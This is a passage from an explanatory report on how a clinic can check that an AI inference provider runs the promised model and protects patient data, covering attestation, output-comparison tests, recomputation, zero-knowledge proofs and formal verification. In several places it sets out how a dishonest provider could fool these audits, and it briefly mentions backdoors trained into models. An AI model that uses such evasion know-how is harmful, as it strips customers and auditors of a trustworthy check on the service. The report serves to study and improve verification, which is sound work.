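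AMD and Intel don't regard physical attacks as breaches of their guarantees. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to the TEE.fail attack, AMD confirms that it plans no mitigation because its TEE technology, SEV-SNP, does not cover physical attacks. Intel's notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also treats such attacks as out of scope. Both companies promise protection from an operator who controls the server's software, but not from one who physically tampers with the hardware.

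Attacks that a chip maker's guarantee is supposed to prevent can also succeed. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two against AMD's chips. Mior, by researchers at ETH Zurich, requires control of the server's start-up firmware and its hypervisor, the software that manages customers' virtual machines, along with a device such as a graphics card. The researchers tried it on only one processor, where it let them read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious machine produced reports that described a harmless one. The researchers argue that AMD's guarantee covers Mior, since AMD tells customers not to trust the start-up firmware. Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

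AMD has treated these two attacks very differently from TEE.fail. It lists fixes for both and planned to send the updates to server makers in November and December. Customers can't install the updates on a provider's servers, but their software can refuse reports from machines that lack them. This is why the patch-level flaw in WhatsApp's system mattered.

### Proving where the machine is

If the chips can't resist someone who opens the case, the clinic needs to know who could open it. An ordinary attestation does not contain this information, so a report from a server in the provider's own workshop would look just like one from a guarded data centre. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach propose adding "proof of cloud", cryptographic evidence that the machine belongs to a known data-centre operator.

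Intel has designed one version, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. When a cloud company installs a machine, it records the machine's identity and signs a statement that the machine is part of its stock. The hardware puts the same identity into every attestation report, so the clinic's software can check that the two identities match.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) developed a more thorough version and tested it on Google's cloud. It combines the processor's report with one from a separate security module, whose certificate comes from the cloud company, and checks that both describe the same physical machine. When a customer rents a whole server, it also verifies the hypervisor, which Intel's version leaves out. However, the system is more complicated to install and maintain.

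Both versions require the clinic to trust the cloud company to guard its buildings and keep accurate records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that someone at a data centre could remove an approved machine, and it would still pass the check until its endorsement expired or the company updated its list. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its customers' machines. Hardin's self-interested motive is stronger here because an attack on the hardware would involve several people and might leave evidence. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting reports only from specific chips known to be in secure places. Meta also had to add controls on which processors WhatsApp's system trusts.

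The large cloud companies vouch for different things. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports from Google's Intel and AMD machines had no signature showing that the machines were Google's. Microsoft's did, but customers could not confirm that Microsoft's published code matched the software running beneath their own. Amazon's reports have a single signature that covers both the software and the operator, so the customer has to trust Amazon. Intel had not yet released the tools for its endorsement scheme.

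The same article describes the armed guards and biometric locks at Google's data centres. These make it hard for a stranger to attach a device to a server, but they don't help if a government orders the cloud company to cooperate. In 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which require the recipient to hand over records and keep the demand secret. According to the article, a company under such an order could capture data as it enters or leaves the TEE. Spreading the work across several cloud companies would make a wrong answer easier to catch, but the notes could leak from any company that handles them.

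### Is the idea sound?

Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can make AI features private, and that the flaws in WhatsApp's system came from how Meta had built and deployed it. The opposite view is that attestation fails against the party it is supposed to restrain, an operator who owns the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on attestation at Google and comes close to this view. Glaze calls the aim of removing the host from the trusted parties "a bad one", and thinks the real purpose of confidential computing is to make it too expensive to force a company to hand over its customers' data.

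The two break-ins fit the first reading, that attestation was badly carried out. Phala could have switched off the developer mode, and NEAR AI could have set a password. But this is little reassurance, because the same kinds of mistake turned up in six systems and experienced reviewers overlooked them for months. Sardar's results also suggest that some of the flaws are in the design. A clinic should probably expect an attested service to have flaws of this kind unless someone has looked hard for them.

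The second reading is right about providers that own their servers. The invented figures in the clinic example included a 5% chance that a dishonest provider could defeat attestation, for a total risk of about 3.5%. A provider with the server in its own building, $1,000 and a competent engineer has a better chance than that. If the chance is 50%, the clinic's total risk is nearly 8%, compared with 12.7% without attestation. Attestation is still useful, since most dishonest providers would find it easier to copy a log file than to extract a key from a processor. But a provider that owns its servers is not justified in telling the clinic that it cannot read the notes.

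If the provider rents its servers from a large cloud company, it would need an accomplice in the data centre, and a figure near the original 5% is more plausible. The clinic should therefore ask who owns the machines and what evidence the provider can give of where they are. The answer will matter for years because the weakness that Chuang and colleagues found will remain until operators replace the processors. By contrast, NEAR AI had fixed SGLang on all its servers by 9 November, a day after the intruder could have been reading requests.

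## Checking a computation without trusting the machine that did it

Attestation evidence comes from the provider's own hardware, so someone who can forge the hardware's reports can fool the clinic. An auditor can instead start from the service's answers and compare them with the real model's, repeat some of the provider's work on another computer, or ask for a cryptographic proof that the provider did the work correctly. These methods all test the claim about execution, which is that a given answer came from M and not from a cheaper substitute.

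Besides substituting a cheaper model, a provider can save money by *quantizing* the model, or storing each weight with fewer digits. A quantized model uses less memory, often runs faster and gives much the same answers, so customers may never notice.

A service can also change without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a fault in its inference service had gone undetected for weeks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service was failing to pick the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Attestation would probably not have helped, since the machines were presumably running the software Anthropic had installed.

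### Comparing a service's answers with the real model's

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs of M can give different answers to the same question. An auditor therefore can't check the service just by putting a question to both it and a trusted copy of M and looking for a difference. The auditor has to compare two collections of answers and judge whether one model could plausibly have written both.

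Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates:

gap = average matches between two reference answers + average matches between two service answers − 2 × average matches between a reference answer and a service answer

If both collections come from the same model, an answer resembles the other collection about as much as its own, so the gap is close to zero.

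Suppose the trusted copy answers a dosing question with "5 mg daily" and "5 mg nightly", while the service answers "10 mg daily" and "10 mg weekly". The two answers from each source match in two word positions. The four mixed pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. The gap is the sum of the two same-source counts minus twice the mixed average, or 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. To test whether this is chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sources and recalculates the gap. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, with gaps of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. A random split would therefore produce a gap as large as the real one a third of the time, so the auditor needs many more answers.

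Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for instance by quantizing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected the alteration a median of 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

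In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1.

A failed test shows a difference but not its cause. The company might have compressed the weights, added a watermark or mishandled a setting. Only two of the nine had disclosed any change that would affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantization and still passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together, though the researchers shared their results with none of the companies before publication.)

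### Substitutions that escape

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways a dishonest provider could beat such tests. The researchers made the substitutions themselves, so their results measure how well the tests work and don't show how many companies cheat.

Compressed weights were very hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Compression barely changed test scores either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before compression and 77.8% after. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't work, because it may give its family name but not the numerical precision of its weights, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name.

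Gao's test caught 8-bit versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time. The earlier median of 77.4% also covers coarser changes, such as 4-bit weights. The test did better on larger models, but it became less effective when the provider mixed in answers from the real model. When only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

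Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token. These probabilities change with even small changes to the weights, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence that software alone can provide. But they also vary with the hardware, and several providers, including Anthropic, did not offer them in March 2025.

Cruder substitutions are easier to find. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount or in countries where the makers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had used, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions to an endpoint and identifies the known model whose answers match most closely. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the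 advertised model. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the tests' error rates on six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, while Gao's test missed about 19% and wrongly flagged about 5%. If one provider in ten makes substitutions like these, a flag from LLMmap raises the probability of substitution from 10% to about 78%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.6%. A pass is much less informative if the provider may only be compressing the weights or substituting another model now and then.

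The medical results are more worrying for the clinic. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an auditor who relied on the name it returned would have passed them. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the lower scores.

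### Why honest machines disagree

An auditor who has M's weights can give M the same prompt the provider received, with settings that always choose the most likely token, and check whether the answers are identical. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts, the answers from a commercial service never exactly matched those from their own machine.

The main reason is that a computer rounds after each step, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,004, which again rounds to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

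On a graphics chip, the order in which numbers are added depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. A different order changes the result only slightly, but occasionally that changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that gave the same model the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. Special software can keep the order constant, which makes exact checks possible, but only if the auditor uses the same chips and software as the provider.

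Auditors can avoid most of the problem by giving M the question and the provider's finished answer, rather than having M generate its own, and looking at what M calculates at each position. Every position starts from the provider's text, so an early difference doesn't make the later ones diverge. This is also faster than generating an answer, because M can process all the positions at once. Small numerical differences remain, and the recomputation schemes differ mainly in how they allow for them.

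### Repeating the work, within a tolerance

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps a fingerprint of its calculation. Just before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it computes several thousand intermediate numbers, called activations. Rounding affects the small ones most, so the provider records the positions and values of only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. The provider stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, much as two points determine a straight line. Each record takes 258 bytes.

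The auditor runs M over the finished text and compares the largest activations it gets with the record. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size), or if the finer digits of the others differ too much on average. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, but results from 8-bit calculations were much closer to the honest range.

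*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check text that strangers' computers had generated for training a model. Checking the text could be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in TOPLOC. A provider can have a cheaper model write the answer, then run M over it once and record M's activations. The record will be genuine even though M did not generate the answer.

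Karvonen and colleagues close this loophole with Token-DiFR, a method that checks the choice of each token. Suppose M gives the token "5" a score of 4.0 and "10" a score of 3.2. Typical software adds a random number to each score, say 0.1 and 0.7, and picks the token with the highest total, in this case "5" with 4.1 against 3.9. The random numbers are generated from a starting number called a *seed*, so an auditor with the same seed and weights can recalculate both totals. If the provider returned "10", its token fell short by 0.2, which rounding might explain. A shortfall of 3 would be much more suspicious. Token-DiFR averages these shortfalls over many tokens.

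With a shared seed, the auditor and an honest provider chose the same token more than 98% of the time. Given 300 tokens from an honest run and 300 from a run with 4-bit weights, Token-DiFR could tell which was which more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting compression of only the model's stored record of the conversation took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model tested, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the auditor also had to allow for different chips. The method adds no overhead for the provider, but the provider has to accept a seed from the customer and reveal how it picks tokens.

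An auditor who doesn't share a seed with a service can still test it by asking it to always choose the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to those of the full model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further off, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the real model only for customers who ask for the most likely token.

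TOPLOC and Token-DiFR both require the auditor to have M's weights, which rules out proprietary models unless the developer runs the check itself. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round this, called AFTUNE. The provider divides the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, into blocks. For each request, it saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the client their hashes. The client can later choose any block to be checked. A TEE on the provider's side loads that block's weights, confirms that the saved numbers match the hashes, recalculates the block's output and compares it with the saved one. The client never sees the weights, and the TEE has to hold only a small part of the model.

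Keeping these records made answers 4–15% slower on two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, and each check took 6 to 27 seconds. The tolerance is a weak point in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, because ordinary rounding errors are so large that an attacker could hide harmful changes among them. The researchers therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers. AFTUNE also inherits the weaknesses of the TEE that does the checking.

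### How many answers to check

Nobody has to recheck everything. Suppose a provider fakes a share q of its answers and an auditor checks a share p at random. The chance that any particular answer is both fake and checked is pq, so the chance that it does not expose the provider is 1 − pq. After n answers, the chance of having caught at least one fake is:

1 − (1 − pq)^n

If the provider fakes 10% of its answers and the auditor checks 1%, then pq is 0.001. Over 3,000 answers the chance of catching a fake is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%, for about 30 checks. The result depends heavily on how much the provider cheats:

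| Share of answers faked | Caught within 3,000 answers | Caught within 30,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a provider that routinely cheats to save money, but they give an individual patient little protection, because a single faked answer has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a fake. If it detects only 80% of fakes, the chance in the first example falls from 95% to about 91%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 30 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, so the auditor needs stronger evidence than a single flag before accusing anyone. Pooling many answers into one test, as Karvonen and colleagues do, helps with this.

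The provider also must not know which answers the auditor will check. In AFTUNE, the provider has to send the hashes before the client chooses a block, so it can't change the calculation afterwards. If a clinic rechecked a real question on another company's machine, it would expose the patient's notes to that company. The clinic could instead mix questions about invented patients into its normal traffic and recheck only those, as long as the provider couldn't tell them from real ones.

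*INTELLECT-2* adds rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Suppose a provider saves one cent with each faked answer and the auditor checks 1% of answers. A penalty of more than $1 per detected fake makes cheating unprofitable, if the checks are reliable. Penalties work better here than for the promise to delete patients' notes, because a provider that cheats routinely is much more likely to be caught.

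Karvonen and colleagues estimate that running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens, so rechecking 30 answers of 500 tokens each would cost a few cents. Finding a trustworthy machine that can run M costs more.

### Checking a product without redoing it

An auditor can sometimes confirm a result with much less work than it took to produce it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the result of such a multiplication.

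Suppose a provider claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The auditor picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, one for each column of C. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two are always equal.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider claims that the last number is 51. The auditor could pick any of four lists:

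| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

Half of the lists expose this error, and at least half will expose an error in any wrong matrix. If one entry of C is wrong, we can fix every number in r except the one for that entry's column. Switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, in that entry's row, by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero both before and after the switch, so at least one of the two lists exposes the error. All possible lists pair up this way, so an error passes a round with probability at most one half. The probability that it passes 20 rounds with fresh lists is at most 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

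Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion individual multiplications. A round of Freivalds' check takes about 50 million, so 20 rounds take about 1 billion, nearly 70 times less work. The check saves the most work when the model processes many tokens together. If the model processes one token at a time, each step multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers, and checking the result takes no less work than calculating it.

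Freivalds' check can't verify a proprietary model by itself, because the auditor has to see A and B, and one of them contains M's weights. It also requires the two sides to be exactly equal, which rounding prevents, and it doesn't cover the steps between the matrix products. But modern cryptographic proofs rest on the same idea, that a random test chosen after the provider has committed to its answer will probably expose an error anywhere in it.

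### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A provider uses a *commitment* to record its answer so that nobody else can read it and the provider can't change it later. A simple commitment is the hash of a secret number joined to some random digits. The provider can publish a commitment to M's weights once, and every later proof can refer to it.

A *zero-knowledge proof* then shows that an answer follows from the committed weights without revealing them. A small case shows how this is possible. Suppose M's secret weights are 3 and 5, the clinic's input is 2 and 1, and the provider reports the weighted sum, 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. To prove that this is right:

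1. The provider picks two random numbers as a mask, say 4 and 9. It commits to them and announces their weighted sum, 4 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 17.
2. The clinic replies with a random number, say 10.
3. The provider multiplies each weight by 10, adds the mask and sends the results, 34 and 59.
4. The clinic checks that 34 × 2 + 59 × 1 equals 17 + 10 × 11. Both are 127.

The clinic also has to know that the provider made 34 and 59 from the committed weights and mask. Certain commitments allow this, because anyone can combine the sealed envelopes in the same way as the numbers inside them. The clinic doesn't learn the weights, since it never sees the mask. (Real systems use remainders after division by a huge prime number, so that the masked values give nothing away.)

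If the provider had reported 12 instead of 11, the clinic would have expected 17 + 120 = 137 but got 127. The provider could have passed the check by announcing 7 instead of 17, but only if it had guessed that the clinic would pick 10. If the clinic picks from a large enough range of numbers, the provider has almost no chance of guessing correctly.

A language model calculates billions of weighted sums for each token. A useful system has to prove them together, along with operations such as exponentials that aren't simple sums and products. The provider first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because the proofs need exact equations. Ong and colleagues point out that this conversion can make the answers worse. The proof covers the converted model, so that is the version the clinic's pharmacist should have tested.

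The proofs are still very slow to produce. Gao and colleagues report that proving one prediction by MobileNet, a small model that classifies images, took 41 minutes in 2022. A 2024 system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds, about 13 minutes, for one pass through a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds for commitments. ZKTorch, from 2025, took about 2,646 seconds per token for the version with 7 billion. (Ong and colleagues give the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but Karvonen and colleagues give it as the time to produce one, which fits the purpose of these systems better.) Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (June 2026) still put the slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

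Ong and colleagues estimate that, for an answer of 2,000 tokens, zkLLM would need 23 days to compute commitments and another 18 days to prove the answer. These figures are probably too high. The weights don't change between tokens, so the provider can reuse the commitment to them. And if one pass over the finished text can cover every token, as it does in TOPLOC, the provider may not need a separate proof for each. If so, proving 30 randomly chosen answers out of the clinic's 3,000 would take less than seven hours. An auditor could collect these proofs overnight, though a doctor could not wait for one before giving a dose.

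For now, recomputation is the practical choice when the auditor can get the model's weights. For proprietary models, the clinic has to choose between slow proofs and methods that rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE). Comparing the text of answers needs no help from the provider, but it can miss the cost-saving changes that a careful, dishonest provider would choose.

### Correct computation, wrong answer

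All of these methods compare what the provider did with what M would have done. Like attestation, they don't test whether M is any good or show what the provider does with patients' notes. They would also miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone trained into the model before the provider committed to its weights, because that behavior is part of M.

A model's ordinary mistakes also pass these checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 16% of the MedQA questions wrong even when accessed through Google's own service. A valid proof for each of those wrong answers would have confirmed only that Gemini produced it.

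## Mathematical proofs about software and about models

Formal verification can show what a program will do on inputs nobody has tried. It is a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that a program meets a *specification*, an exact statement of what it must or must not do. If the provider could prove that its software never stores a request, the clinic wouldn't have to rely on an auditor to notice every line of code that might store one.

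### Specification, model and proof

Suppose a small program multiplies a patient's weight in kilograms by 2 to get a dose in milligrams. The specification is that it returns exactly twice the weight for every whole-number weight from 1 to 200. A tester tries fifty weights between 40 and 120 and gets the right dose every time.

A proof also needs a *model* of the program, which here means a mathematical description of how the machine runs it. If the model uses ordinary whole numbers, the proof is trivial. But suppose the real machine can count only to 255 before it starts again from 0. For a patient who weighs 128 kg, it calculates 256, stores 0 and recommends no drug. The proof fails at 128 if the model includes this limit, but the proof that uses ordinary whole numbers is still valid and misses the bug.

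Tests run the real program on the real machine, so they don't depend on anyone's description of it, but they cover only the inputs the tester tries. The tester could try all 200 weights here, but most programs accept far more inputs. The number of possible files under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. By reasoning about the program's steps, someone can prove a claim about every input. For example, to prove that a program copying a file into memory piece by piece never writes outside its allotted memory, it's enough to show that it starts inside that memory and that no step can take it outside, whatever the file contains.

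People write these proofs in languages such as Lean and Rocq, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model.

The checker can't detect omissions in the description. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports on 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

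### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs about real software used to take a huge amount of work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs in a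 few weeks. Each proof shows that, for every input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While trying to prove that the libraries were safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

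The proofs assume that the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, contains all the code it uses and has a fixed amount of memory. They also assume that Linux behaves as mathematically described. Claude patched some of the libraries first and failed to prove some other targets, so 123 is not a success rate.

The comparison with seL4 also slightly overstates what the newer work proves. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a library proven never to crash can still give wrong answers. A no-crash proof would not have protected NEAR AI either, because leaving an administrative function without a password doesn't make a program crash.

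These proofs have one considerable advantage for a clinic that relies on attestation, because they are about the compiled program, which is also what the hardware measures. If a corrupted compiler had inserted code into the program, as in Thompson's attack, the proof would have to cover the corrupted version. An older approach is to verify the compiler itself, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts the C compiler CompCert among the field's early successes.

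Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete run of an ordinary kind of x86 Linux program.

### Proving that a service keeps nothing

A provider could run a program that never crashes but still sends every patient's notes to a log. Daniel Kang's research group has therefore tried to prove properties closer to the provider's promise about data. The group's project, Confine, has two designs.

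Verity is a service that the group built to be easy to verify. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 0.6 billion weights. The main result, as Kang states it, is that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the encrypted channel of the client who asked. This rules out a kind of leak that memory safety does not. A language model stores intermediate numbers computed from the conversation while it writes an answer. If the service reused that memory without clearing it, information about one clinic's patient could affect the answer to another clinic's question, even though the program never accessed a forbidden memory address.

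Bastion takes an existing program, llama2.c, without changing it. This short program runs Meta's Llama 2 models, and the proof is again about the compiled version. It shows that the program cannot create, change or delete files, and that it can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights arranged like those of Llama 2 7B, which is how it can cover a model with 7 billion weights. It would therefore still hold if the weights were random and every dose were wrong.

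The assumptions matter as much as the results:

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| System | A purpose-built service for Qwen3-0.6B | Unmodified llama2.c |
| What the proof covers | Where successful responses come from and where they go | Changes to files, and where output goes |
| What it takes for granted | The client has approved the right model and software | Whatever reads the private channel handles the output properly |

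Both proofs apply only to runs that fit the group's mathematical description of the system. Both also need attestation to connect the proved program to the one that is running, so a provider that extracts a signing key from its own processor can bypass the proofs' guarantees. Both systems are tiny by commercial standards. NEAR AI's servers run SGLang, a much larger program that handles many customers at once on graphics chips, and neither proof covers software of that kind.

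Still, planted secrets and human reviewers can both miss a leak, whereas a proof covers every run its description allows.

### Bounding what a network can output

Neither design shows whether a model's answers are any good. Showing that would require a proof about the network of weighted sums that produces them. The property researchers have studied most is *local robustness*, which means that changing an input by no more than a stated distance does not alter the output. For instance, an image classifier is robust around a photograph if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most 1/255 of the full range.

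The simplest way to prove robustness uses intervals. Suppose a neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The smallest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so two calculations cover all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. A verifier passes the range [0.5, 1.1] on to the next layer and continues to the end of the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the network is robust for the whole range of inputs.

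But the ranges get looser with depth. Suppose a second neuron computes x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second result from the first. Interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 to 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. But the difference equals x₁ − 2x₂, which can only range from −0.2 to 0.4. Reaching −0.4 would require x₁ to be 0.4 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other at once. Every layer adds more of these impossible combinations, and in a deep network the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything, even when the network is robust.

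A verifier can tighten these bounds by splitting the problem. If it handles x₁ from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6 separately, the combined range shrinks to [−0.3, 0.5]. But halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces over a million cases. The best tools also track how different neurons depend on the same inputs, so they need fewer splits.

### How large a network can be

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on how thirteen such tools performed in July 2026. In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. These are some of the networks involved:

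| Network | Purpose | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Telling aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | Classifying images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet network | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG16 | Classifying images | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

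VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but only 18 tasks concerned it, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. The number of weights can also be misleading, since another benchmark included networks with up to 67 million weights and only two inputs. The winner's 94% applies to tasks that people chose for a contest with time limits, so it isn't a general success rate.

The vision transformers are the networks most similar to a language model like M. Their designers limited them to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them, and they label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. If M has 70 billion weights, it's about a million times larger than they are.

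Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but makes it somewhat less accurate. One network in the competition labels 57% of images correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 35% would still be labeled correctly after any change of up to 8/255 per pixel value. A similar network labels 84% correctly, and 66% are proven to stay correct under changes of up to 2/255.

The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect or unsupported result for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. When a tool reports that a property holds, it doesn't have to supply a proof that a separate checker can verify, unlike Claude's work on the 123 libraries. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers.

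Even if someone could prove that M is robust, the proof might not help the clinic much. A model that answers every question with "5 mg" is perfectly robust, even though many of its answers would be wrong. There is also no obvious way to measure distance between questions, since "10 mg" and "100 mg" differ by one character, while "twice daily" and "every 12 hours" look quite different and mean almost the same.

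In the safeNLP benchmark, which includes questions put to medical chatbots, researchers try to get round this by rewriting a sentence in many ways that keep its meaning. They use a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, then draw the smallest box that contains all the lists. The tool tries to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A provider could use such a classifier to filter dangerous questions before they reach M. But nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers, and a doctor's phrasing of the question may fall outside the box.

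### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of proofs, which is to give AI systems quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world. Each guarantee would need three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so it need not be absolute.

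This could be done for a very simple version of the clinic's problem. Suppose M recommends 100 mg of a drug a day. In the world model, each dose raises the level in the patient's blood by 2 mg per litre, and between 30% and 50% of the previous level remains a day later. The specification is that the level never goes above 5. The level is 2 after the first dose. If it is at most 4 after any dose, at most 2 remains the next day, and the next dose raises it to at most 4. The level therefore never goes above 4, so the dose meets the specification.

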